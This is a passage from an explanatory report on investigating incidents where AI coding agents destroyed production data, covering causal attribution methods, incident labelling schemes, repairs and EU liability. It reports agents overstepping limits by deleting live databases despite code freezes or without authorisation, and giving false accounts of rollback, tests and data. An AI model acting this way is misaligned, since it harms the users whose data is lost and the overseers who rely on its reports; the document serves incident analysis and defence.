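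Models may also behave differently in a test, and even small changes in wording can cause this. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, the same tasks with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. The agent exceeded its authority in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. A replay whose instructions spell out the limits more clearly than the user did could therefore make a careless agent look safe.

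The measured rate also depends on how a test selects and scores its cases. Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands took out-of-scope actions in 1.1% of runs on that earlier benchmark and in 42.8% on *SNARE*. *SNARE* counts any file the agent adds or deletes without being asked, and it concentrates on situations that have already caused trouble. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the agent oversteps in ordinary use.

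If an incident is famous, the model may also have read about it. When Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replay, the models named the right incident in 12 of 108 cases. Those 12 replays produced harm about as often as the rest, so recognition didn't obviously make the models more careful, but 12 cases are too few to be sure. Safety filters can also interfere, as in the later tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5, where Anthropic's filter returned empty replies in 30 of the replays. Investigators should exclude these runs from the count, because an empty reply doesn't show what the model would have done.

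## Weighing and recording several causes

Replays and records often show that any of several changes would have prevented the loss. For example, a read-only login would have blocked the command, a gate would have held it for approval, and another model might not have proposed it. The investigator must then decide which conditions to call causes, whether some matter more than others, and how to record them so that others can compare the incident with similar ones.

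### The but-for test

Lawyers and accident investigators usually start with the but-for test, under which a condition is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the invented case of the lost freeze, correcting any one of the scaffold's summary, the model's unchecked command and the login's access would have saved the data, so all three pass the test and it gives no basis for choosing between them.

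*Causes and Explanations*, a formal theory of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, uses the example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a forest. If it takes both matches to burn the forest down, each arsonist is a cause of the fire. The second part of the work adds that only the two together explain the fire, because people told about one arsonist would still look for the accomplice. A report that blames a deletion on the model alone is also incomplete, because readers will still ask why the database accepted the command.

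The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. The deletion would not have happened if nobody had created the table, or if the developer had taken the day off. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) notes that this kind of dependence is enough for causation under Halpern and Pearl's definition, and that later versions of the theory therefore consider what is normal. Whether it is normal for a login to be able to delete live tables depends on the task, and the substitution test can help judge this.

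### When either fault would have been enough

The but-for test can fail to identify any cause when two faults would each have been enough to produce the failure. Suppose the scaffold left the freeze out of the summary, and the model would have ignored the freeze even if it had been included. Restoring the missing sentence would not save the table, because this model would ignore it. Using a more obedient model would not save it either, because that model wouldn't know about the freeze, and dropping the table would be a reasonable step without that knowledge. The tool maker and the model developer could each run a replay and truthfully report that their own repair would have changed nothing.

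The arsonists pose the same problem if one match is enough to burn the forest. As *Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) explains, the simple test then fails, because stopping one arsonist does not stop the fire. Halpern and Pearl solve this by changing some other fact before applying the test. If one arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the other, so the other's match counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, the first arsonist's match is also a cause.

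The theory needs further conditions for cases where one fault takes effect before the other can. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If the analyst records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes. If the analyst also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's does.

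The scaffold never passed the freeze to the model, so the model could not ignore it, just as Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The investigator can use the trajectory to record whether the model broke a rule that was in its input. Once that is recorded, the scaffold's omission is a cause of this loss and the model's tendency to ignore freezes is not. The tendency still needs fixing, though, because if the tool maker repaired only the scaffold, the same model would drop the next frozen table.

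Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, stresses that the definition gives an answer only relative to a causal model, which is a chosen set of variables and rules for how they affect one another. Two reasonable causal models of the same event can give different answers. Halpern considers this an advantage, since people can then argue about which one describes the world better. He also points out that a causal model of a patient's lung cancer can't identify smoking as a cause if it has no variable for smoking. Similarly, an incident form with no field for permissions can't identify them as a cause.

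### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern also propose a number for how much a cause mattered. They define the degree of responsibility as:

1 ÷ (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

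Suppose an agent can find three production logins, each able to delete the database. Someone would have to revoke two of them before revoking the third made any difference, so each login has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the database's exposure. Chockler and Halpern suggest using this measure to assess fault tolerance, because low degrees mean that a working system does not rely on any single component. For a harmful outcome, low degrees mean that removing one cause is not enough, so revoking one login would leave the database exposed.

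In the original case of the lost freeze, the model, the scaffold and the permissions were each necessary, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the total is 3. The measure doesn't divide responsibility between them, so an investigator who assigns a third to each has added an assumption that isn't in the theory.

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

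A developer who leaves a token in a project file faces a similar uncertainty. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that this will lead an agent to delete the live database, their degree of blame is about 0.05, even if the deletion happens and would not have happened without the token. Basing the figure on what the developer should have known would raise it, for example if the documentation clearly stated what the token could do. Chockler and Halpern don't offer the measure as a full account of moral responsibility, since it leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had.

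### Why safety researchers reject a single root cause

James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, distinguished active failures, which are unsafe acts by people working directly with a system, from latent conditions. These are weaknesses that designers and managers create, often long before an accident. In his "Swiss cheese" model, each layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. When an agent deletes data, its command resembles an active failure, while a token with broad permissions or a missing gate is a latent condition.

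Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects the idea that an accident is a chain of failures. Her method starts from the constraints that should have kept the system safe, such as "a development session must not delete live data". The investigator then examines everyone and everything that should have enforced each constraint, including the tool maker, the hosting platform and the customer, and asks what information the people involved had and why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

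On this view, components can combine to cause an accident even when each works as its designer intended. In the ANCHOR results, GPT-5.4-Mini did far worse in one scaffold than in the other, which shows how much the combination can matter. Leveson also argues that where investigators stop looking for earlier causes is partly arbitrary, and that they often stop at an operator's mistake. With coding agents, it is just as tempting to stop at the model's command.

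A weakness of these methods is that they can produce long lists of causes. A report with fifteen causes may be accurate and still leave a company unsure where to begin. A long list can also suit a company that would rather spread the blame. Numbers can help rank the causes if readers know what the numbers measure.

### A worked example: shares of cause

Suppose a company measures how often its agent deletes live data. These invented figures are deletions per 10,000 tasks when the agent has production access:

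| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 10 |
| New model | 20 | 2 |

Without production access, the deletion rate is always 0. The gate stops nine in ten deletions with either model. The company was using the old model with production access and no gate, so it had 100 deletions per 10,000 tasks. It wants to know how much of that rate to attribute to each condition.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to divide a joint result among its causes. The investigator starts with the safest system (new model, gate, no access), introduces the three conditions one at a time, and records how many deletions each adds. Because the order affects these numbers, the investigator repeats this for all six orders and averages the results for each condition.

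| Order of introduction | Old model adds | Missing gate adds | Access adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, gate, access | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Model, access, gate | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Gate, model, access | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gate, access, model | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Access, model, gate | 8 | 90 | 2 |
| Access, gate, model | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Average | 28 | 33 | 39 |

The old model therefore gets 28% of the total, the missing gate 33% and access 39%.

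In the system the company actually had, installing the new model alone cuts deletions from 100 to 20, preventing 80% of them. Adding the gate alone prevents 90%, and removing access alone prevents 100%. These figures add up to 270% because more than one repair could prevent the same deletion.

### Why a share does not measure prevention

Shapley shares divide the deletions among the conditions so that each deletion is counted only once. If a deletion needed all three conditions, each condition gets a third of it. But fixing any one of the three would have prevented the whole deletion. A manager who took "model: 28%" to mean that a better model would prevent 28% of deletions would therefore underestimate the better model's effect by a factor of almost three.

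A share can also overstate how much a repair would help. In the case where the scaffold had dropped the freeze and the model would have ignored it anyway, the Shapley method gives each fault 50%, even though repairing only one of them would not prevent the failure.

Shares also depend on how the investigator lists the causes. Suppose the report splits access into two necessary conditions: the token was too broad, and somebody left it where the agent could find it. With four conditions, the same calculation gives each of these about 28%, so the total for access rises from 39% to 55%. The model's share falls from 28% to 21% and the missing gate's from 33% to 24%, although the system is unchanged and the new model would still prevent 80% of deletions. A model developer who helps write the report would therefore benefit from listing the customer's mistakes as many separate conditions.

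The old model's share also depends on which replacement it is compared with. If the only available replacement caused 90 deletions without the gate and 9 with it, the share would fall to 3.5%, even though the old model's behavior hadn't changed. The lower share reflects a useful fact, which is that switching to that replacement would prevent only 10% of deletions.

The repairs also interact. The new model prevents 80 deletions per 10,000 tasks without the gate but only 8 with it. For these reasons, an investigator who reports shares should also publish the table of rates, so that readers can work out the effect of any combination of repairs.

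The rates can also help with a single incident. If the new model causes 80% fewer deletions on the same kind of task, there is at least an 80% chance that it would have avoided a given deletion by the old one. The chance may be higher, because the new model may make some of its deletions on tasks the old model would have handled safely. The investigator can then describe the old model as a probable but-for cause. This assumes that the incident was typical of the tasks used to calculate the rates, which may not be true of an unusual accident.

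### One label or several

People who collect hundreds of incidents can't publish a table of rates for each one, so they use labels. The design of the labels determines whether readers can still see that several causes combined to produce a failure.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) give each failure one source label: "Agentic" for avoidable behaviour by the agent, "Non-Agentic" for an external condition outside its direct control, or "Mixed" when both contributed materially. For example, a wrong argument in a tool call is agentic, an outage of an outside service is non-agentic, and a malformed response that the agent fails to check is mixed. The labels do not distinguish model failures from scaffold failures.

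Li and colleagues labelled 618 of 1,196 failures from GitHub agentic, 568 non-agentic and only ten mixed. Their method removes many joint causes before anyone assigns a label, so the low mixed count doesn't show that joint causes are rare. A language model split 467 GitHub discussions into steps containing a single fault each, and people checked the divisions. This produced the 1,196 records. Under this method, the PocketOS deletion might become one record for the agent's wrong guess and another for the overly broad token, and neither would show that the loss required both.

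Coders in this scheme also use "mixed" when the evidence doesn't point to one dominant source, so a proven joint cause and an unsolved case can get the same label. A second person independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and agreed fairly well with the original labels, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But a sample of that size would typically contain only one or two mixed cases, so the score barely measures whether people can recognise them.

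The source label also didn't always match where developers fixed the failure. Li and colleagues looked at 50 failures that occurred while agents were carrying out actions, and found a visible fix for 17. Developers had fixed all ten of the non-agentic failures outside the agent. They fixed four of the seven agentic failures in the agent itself, and the other three by changing configuration, the framework or documentation. The sample is small, but it suggests that a repair sometimes belongs in a different part of the system from the one that caused the failure.

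*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) allows a reviewer to name a primary cause and contributing causes. Its nine categories include "Agent", "Environment", "Governance" and, unusually, "Authority". In its example, a travel agent program tries to buy a ticket that exceeds its user's budget. If the system recorded the budget correctly and blocked the purchase, the paper classifies the failure as "Agent/Authority". If the system's description of the task left out a valid rule, the failure might instead belong under "WorldModel".

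In this scheme, "Authority" is closer to authorisation than to permissions, because it concerns what the user delegated. Wang and colleagues also propose an architecture in which holding a credential does not by itself give an agent the authority to change anything. This distinction would help in a case like PocketOS, where the agent had a working token but nobody had asked it to delete a volume. However, the categories don't separate model from scaffold. Wang and colleagues also present the method with constructed examples, so it is unknown how consistently reviewers would apply it.

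Al Hasan and Biswas let coders choose as many contributing factors as applied. The most common, failing to give the user's instructions enough priority, applied to 244 of the 547 incidents. The coders made 897 assignments across all seven factors, about 1.6 per incident. Percentages from a scheme like this add up to more than 100, so they can't be treated as shares of the total.

| Scheme | Labels for each record | How it codes a joint cause | Place for permissions |
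|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One source | "Mixed", or separate records | None of its own |
| *Testing Agentic Service Systems* | One primary, plus contributing causes | Names each cause | "Authority", mainly for what the user delegated |
| Al Hasan and Biswas, contributing factors | As many as apply | Lists every factor | None |
| Al Hasan and Biswas, model or scaffold | One | Chooses one side | None |

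A single primary label makes incidents easier to count and to send to the right team, but people choose it by different rules. One reviewer may pick the last mistake before the harm, another the earliest, and a third whichever part is easiest to fix. If a database needs a primary label, its documentation should state the rule for choosing it, and contributing causes should be kept in a separate field.

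### Recording the Replit case

A fuller record would give each condition its own row and state whether the loss depended on it. For the Replit deletion, the public evidence supports something like this:

| Condition | Did the loss depend on it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A development session could change the live database | Probably, if the loss began in development | Replit's statement that an agent in development deleted the data |
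| The agent ran `npm run db:push` despite a written rule | Unsettled, because the push may have changed nothing | The agent's own text and Drizzle's documentation |
| No gate stopped database commands | Unsettled until someone identifies the command that removed the data | Inference from Lemkin's account |
| The scaffold dropped the freeze from the model's input | Unknown | No published trajectory |

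If a form allowed only one label, an investigator would probably choose "model", because the agent confessed. That label would combine the agent's breach of the freeze and the loss of the data, two events that the table records separately.

The record also needs different entries for "no" and "unknown". If an investigator leaves the scaffold row blank because they have no trajectory to examine, a later researcher counting labels could easily misread the blank as ruling out the scaffold.

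### What incident counts can show

Al Hasan and Biswas's collection is the most useful for this question because they tried to separate model failures from scaffold failures. A vote among three language models cut the 16,586 GitHub issues to 789, and people then confirmed 547 of those as incidents. Of the 326 serious incidents, 176 were high (severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work) and 150 were critical (immediate and irreversible harm).

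They then examined 15 incidents more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the scaffold. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% interval for the model's share would run from about 36% to 80%, so the model could be responsible for most failures or for a clear minority. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 370 incidents.

Al Hasan and Biswas also drew the 15 cases from the three most common contributing factors, so they weren't a random sample of all the incidents. This left out incidents identified only by less common factors, including badly configured tools and failure to retrieve earlier context, which they associate more closely with the scaffold. They call the result preliminary.

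Al Hasan and Biswas had no separate category for permissions. They counted "unauthorized operations" as scaffold failures, although such an operation could come from a model that ignored its instructions, a scaffold that failed to block the command or a login that allowed too much. Their wider list of risks includes "authorization bypass", with 100 incidents, but that label describes an agent getting around a restriction, so it wouldn't cover an agent that deleted a database with a login that somebody had deliberately given it.

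The choice of systems also favoured model failures. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 19 systems and excluded six because their GitHub issues mostly concerned the tools, local environments and usage, not the underlying models. They also removed setup errors during manual review. These choices were sensible for a study of how models fail in use, but the final collection therefore can't show how often failures come from the model rather than from everything around it.

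Halamish and Tokarev (2026) compiled a larger collection for Cyera's post *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They started with 7,246 public records, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no attacker. The count of 188 has an obvious commercial use, since Cyera sells a security product called Agent Guardian.

The three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than the published total of 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but the post doesn't say so. The categories also describe what happened rather than why. They include 65 cases of deletion or destroyed code, which Halamish and Tokarev attribute overwhelmingly to coding agents working without confirmation gates, but the two give no breakdown to support this and no comparison with agents that had gates.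 Other incidents involve robotaxis and trading programs, so the total is not a count of coding-agent accidents.

The two collections also differ on when the problem grew. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Al Hasan and Biswas assigned 182 risk labels to incidents from August 2025 alone. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one incident can have several labels and Cyera counted only cases relevant to businesses, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Cyera's sharp rise partly reflects where its researchers looked and what people chose to report.

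Neither collection includes the number of sessions people ran, so readers can't use the counts to rank tools or models by safety. For example, a tool with 100 reported deletions in 10 million sessions has a lower reported rate than one with 20 in 100,000 sessions.

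## Assigning repairs and responsibility

Once an investigator has recorded the causes of a loss, somebody has to decide what to change and who pays. The party that caused the loss, the party best able to prevent the next one and the party that must answer for it can be different, although people often treat identifying them as a single question.

In July 2026, a customer of the hosting company Railway asked Railway's own agent to install LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models, next to a live application. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026) reports that the agent created a new database for LiteLLM but gave LiteLLM the address of the live one, which overwrote the customer's data. On that account, the agent's mistake caused the loss. Railway is best placed to prevent a repeat, because it runs the agent and decides which customers get backups.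 But the customer bore the loss, because Railway's support bot refused to restore anything after user-initiated actions, "which includes actions taken by the Agent on your behalf". The bot also told the customer to switch on backups, then apologised when a screenshot showed that the customer's plan didn't include them.

Railway's policy determines who pays unless somebody challenges it, but neither the policy nor an apology is evidence of what caused a loss. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Grigorev's admission that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" when it destroyed his course platform. Grigorev was describing what he could do differently, but the agent had still proposed the command.

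### The Kiro dispute

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* relays the central claim that engineers let Kiro make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and another were "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder adds that Kiro had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review its changes.

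Amazon replied publicly on 20 February, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a misconfigured role (a set of permissions in Amazon's cloud) could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers had asked about it. Amazon had since made peer review mandatory for production access.

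Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was denying only that it involved AWS.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production and that, "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review. She accepts Amazon's explanation of user error and treats the error as Amazon's failing. Analyst James Andersen said that developers under pressure to deliver give AI too much latitude.

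The two accounts are compatible, because a misconfigured role would explain why the deletion succeeded but not why Kiro attempted it. A competent person with the same role might also have deleted the environment, depending on what the engineers had asked for, which neither side has published.

Amazon's defence also seems to confuse two controls. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. A cloud role determines which commands AWS will accept, while an approval setting determines whether Kiro requests approval before sending them. An overly broad role doesn't explain why nobody stopped the deletion at the approval stage. Somebody may have approved it, or Kiro may not have requested approval.

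| Evidence | Would favour Amazon's account | Would favour the newspaper's sources |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' request and Kiro's trajectory | They asked Kiro to rebuild the environment | They asked for something smaller, and Kiro chose to delete |
| The role as configured and as intended | The intended role would have blocked the deletion | The intended role allowed it too |
| Approval settings and log | An engineer approved a request that clearly named the deletion | Kiro ran the deletion without asking |
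| A replay with the same role, by Kiro and by engineers who don't know the outcome | The engineers delete about as often as Kiro | Kiro deletes far more often |

The first three kinds of evidence are probably in Amazon's internal post-mortem, which The Decoder mentions. Amazon has a formal process for writing post-mortems, called Correction of Error, but its public statement includes no logs.

Amazon and the newspaper that reported the outage each have a reason to prefer their own explanation. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, and its managers wanted 80% of developers to use AI tools every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A tool that deletes live systems is hard to sell, while a badly configured role is an ordinary mistake that a company can fix quickly. For the newspaper, an outage caused by AI makes a better story than a permissions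 error, and its sources were anonymous employees, some of whom may have resented the usage targets.

Engadget also reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence. If Kiro chose the deletion, that explanation fails, because Kiro helped cause the outage. Coincidence is a reasonable explanation only if Kiro just happened to be in use, as it might at a company where most engineers use these tools. For example, if AI tools took part in 60% of production changes, two unrelated outages would both involve one 36% of the time.

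Provisionally, excessive access was a cause, as Amazon admits, and Kiro's choice was probably another. The evidence for Kiro's role comes from anonymous sources, though Amazon didn't deny the deletion when it had an obvious opportunity to. The dispute matters less for responsibility than either side implies, because Amazon made the tool, employed the engineers and controlled the permissions. It must answer to its customers whichever account is correct.

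A similar argument followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. One locked customers out of checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion might have concealed a cause or corrected a mistaken draft. Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, yet Amazon maintained that "the cause was unrelated to AI".

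That conclusion doesn't follow from Amazon's own description. If the engineer would have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, the tool made no difference. If the wiki was just old and the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, the mistake wouldn't have happened without the tool's advice. Amazon also conceded that its systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have", so fixing those systems would help in either case.

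### Ranking the repairs

Ezell and colleagues note that different kinds of causes suggest corrective actions for different parties. When malicious text on a web page hijacks an agent, for example, the developer can better filter the agent's input and the user can block the site. After an accidental deletion, an investigator can likewise list the repairs each party could make, then check whether each repair would still work if the model made the same bad choice again.

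| Repair | Cause it addresses | Needs the model to comply? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the access | Permissions wider than the task | No | Another credential may allow the same thing |
| Separate the environments | Development work can change live data | No | Changes still reach production at release |
| Add a confirmation gate | Risky commands run unseen | No, but a person or rule must catch them | Habitual approval, or commands the rule misses |
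| Keep independent backups | Nobody can undo the loss | No | The service still goes down, and recent changes may be lost |
| Change the instructions | The model lacked a rule or overlooked it | Yes | The scaffold may drop or bury the rule |
| Retrain or replace the model | Bad choices despite good information | Yes | Only lowers the rate of bad choices |

Some scaffold repairs depend on the model following instructions. Repeating a freeze instruction before every database command helps only if the model then follows it, whereas correcting a quoting bug that turns a safe command into a destructive one works either way.

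Repairs that limit the damage rank higher, but the best repair still depends on the work. If an agent's job includes deleting live records, the organisation can require approval for large deletions and keep a backup under a login the agent can't reach. Retraining ranks last for a particular database because its owner can't carry it out or rely on it, but it is the only repair in the table that could help every customer of a model at once, including those who never change a setting.

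Amazon's chosen repair, peer review, is a human check that is independent of the model, but how well it works depends on the reviewers. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% distrusted AI-written code but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-checking tool and benefits from that finding.

### What Replit's changes fixed

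Replit began separating development and production databases within days of the July 2025 deletion. heise online reported that the change was in beta and would reach all users within weeks. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current arrangement, which is a strong repair for the shared database. The agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the agent can view live data only through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes. If an agent's tests emptied a table today, they would normally empty it in the development database.

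Some routes to live data remain:

- **Publishing.** When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the development database's structural changes to production. If the agent has deleted a column in development, publishing can delete the live column and its contents. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy and waits for approval. This is a real gate, but a user who doesn't understand databases has to judge the warning. Even a renamed column loses its data if the user fails to confirm that it is a rename.
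- **Other databases.** The restriction covers only databases that Replit manages. A user can store the login for an outside database among the app's secrets, and code that the agent runs may then be able to change that database.
- **Older apps.** Replit shut down shared databases left over from copied projects on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident. Its instructions still tell users how to check whether an older app has one database for both development and production.
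- **Unpublished apps.** Replit creates the production database when the user publishes. Anyone who loads real records into an unfinished app is keeping them where the agent can change them.

Replit's response is weaker on the code freeze. Replit (2025) introduced Plan mode on 5 September 2025 for discussing work before the agent starts on it, but Replit's current pages are inconsistent about how it works. *Plan mode* describes a switch that lets users plan without modifying code or data. Another page tells users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to state explicitly if they don't want the agent to start building. Such a request depends on the model complying, as Lemkin's freeze did. The switch might withhold the editing tools, or it might only add an instruction. Even if it withholds them, switching to planning can't freeze one table while most other work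 continues. SaaStr wrote soon after the incident that planning mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes", and that still looks correct.

Replit also gave the agent access to its backup documentation, according to SaaStr. The agent is then less likely to make another false statement about rollback, if it reads the documentation and reports it accurately. None of these changes would stop a model from inventing data or misreporting a test.

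If the scaffold had dropped the freeze from the model's input, separate databases would limit the damage without correcting the fault. Such a fault may since have become harder to notice. Replit (2026) announced in February that the agent now compresses its memory in the background, instead of pausing for over 30 seconds and showing a message. This is more convenient, but users lose a cue to repeat an important rule.

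Recovery has improved most clearly. By default, Replit keeps seven days of continuous history for each production database, and users can restore the data to any second in that period. They can also shorten the history to six hours or turn it off. Paid plans offer separate daily backups, but users must enable them. Replit archives a database after 24 hours without use and skips these backups while it is archived. The history and the daily backups all depend on one provider, so a copy held elsewhere is still worthwhile.

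The same feature would help an investigator, because users can now open a past state of the production database without restoring it and count its rows. That check could have shown when Lemkin's data disappeared. Users should do this before any cleanup, because changing the database's credentials may make the earlier history unviewable. Rolling back the development database could also destroy evidence, because it resets the project's files and the agent's memory as well.

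### Verifying a repair

A company's announcement of a repair shows only that the company intended one. To verify the repair, the investigator should first reproduce the failure in a safe copy that lacks the repair, as in any replay.

To test a repair that doesn't depend on the model, the investigator should send the harmful command directly, without going through the model, using the agent's credentials. The database or the gate has to reject it. If the agent is asked to run the command and declines, the barrier hasn't been tested. The investigator should then try the other routes in the access map, because a repair often closes only the one that caused the incident. On Replit, this would mean filling a production database with invented records, trying to delete them from an agent session, and then deleting a column in development and publishing the app. The second test also shows whether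 an ordinary user would understand the warning.

The investigator should test the backups by restoring them in full, counting the rows and recording how long the restoration takes. The investigator should also check whether the agent's login can delete or disable the backups. To test peer review, the organisation can slip a harmless but obviously wrong change into the queue and see whether a reviewer rejects it.

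Tests of new instructions or a new model need repeated runs, as replays do. It takes about 3,000 runs without a deletion to show with 95% confidence that an agent deletes live data in fewer than one in 1,000 such situations. Testing a read-only login takes only one attempt at each kind of change it should block, to confirm that the command is refused.

The repaired system must also stay usable. If a gate interrupts people all day, they will look for a way to turn it off, so the investigator should check a month later whether it is still on. Updates to the model, the scaffold or the hosting platform are reasons to repeat the tests.

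### Reporting duties under EU law

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A deletion that permanently disabled a power company's control system might qualify, but the loss of a contacts database that somebody restored within days probably would not. The Act doesn't define property, so it is unclear whether lost data alone would count.

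Even a deletion that met this definition might not have to be reported. The general reporting duty in Article 73 falls on providers of high-risk systems, and ordinary coding agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act divides duties roughly as follows:

| Role | In a case like Replit's | Main duties relevant to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic | Give technical documentation to companies that build on the model. For models with systemic risk, track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office |
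| System provider | Replit | If the system is high-risk, manage its risks, build in logging and human oversight, and report serious incidents |
| Deployer | SaaStr | If the system is high-risk, follow the provider's instructions, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |

The EU AI Act's duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Anyone relying on a high-risk duty should check its date in the current consolidated text.

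Data protection law is more likely to matter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental destruction or loss of personal data through a security failure is a personal data breach, even if nobody stole anything. The organisation responsible for the data must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. A business that loses its customers' records has this duty no matter which company's agent ran the command.

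### Who pays

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover the Replit or PocketOS deletions. Under the Directive, a person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, which could help a claimant without access to the logs.

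The Directive doesn't cover the destruction of data that the owner uses even partly for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim. If an agent wiped somebody's family photographs, they might have a claim, but a company that lost its booking records would not. If the owner can restore the data from a backup at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate. Contract terms can't remove a person's rights under the Directive.

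Businesses mostly have to rely on their contracts and on national law. Software vendors typically supply a service "as is", exclude liability for lost data and profits, and cap any remaining liability at the fees a customer paid over a recent period, often twelve months. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce such limits, for example after gross negligence. If a company pays $100 a month for a coding agent, and the agent destroys records that cost $50,000 to rebuild, a vendor with a twelve-month cap would owe at most $1,200. An exclusion for lost data could reduce that to nothing, even if an investigation found that the vendor's scaffold was the only cause.
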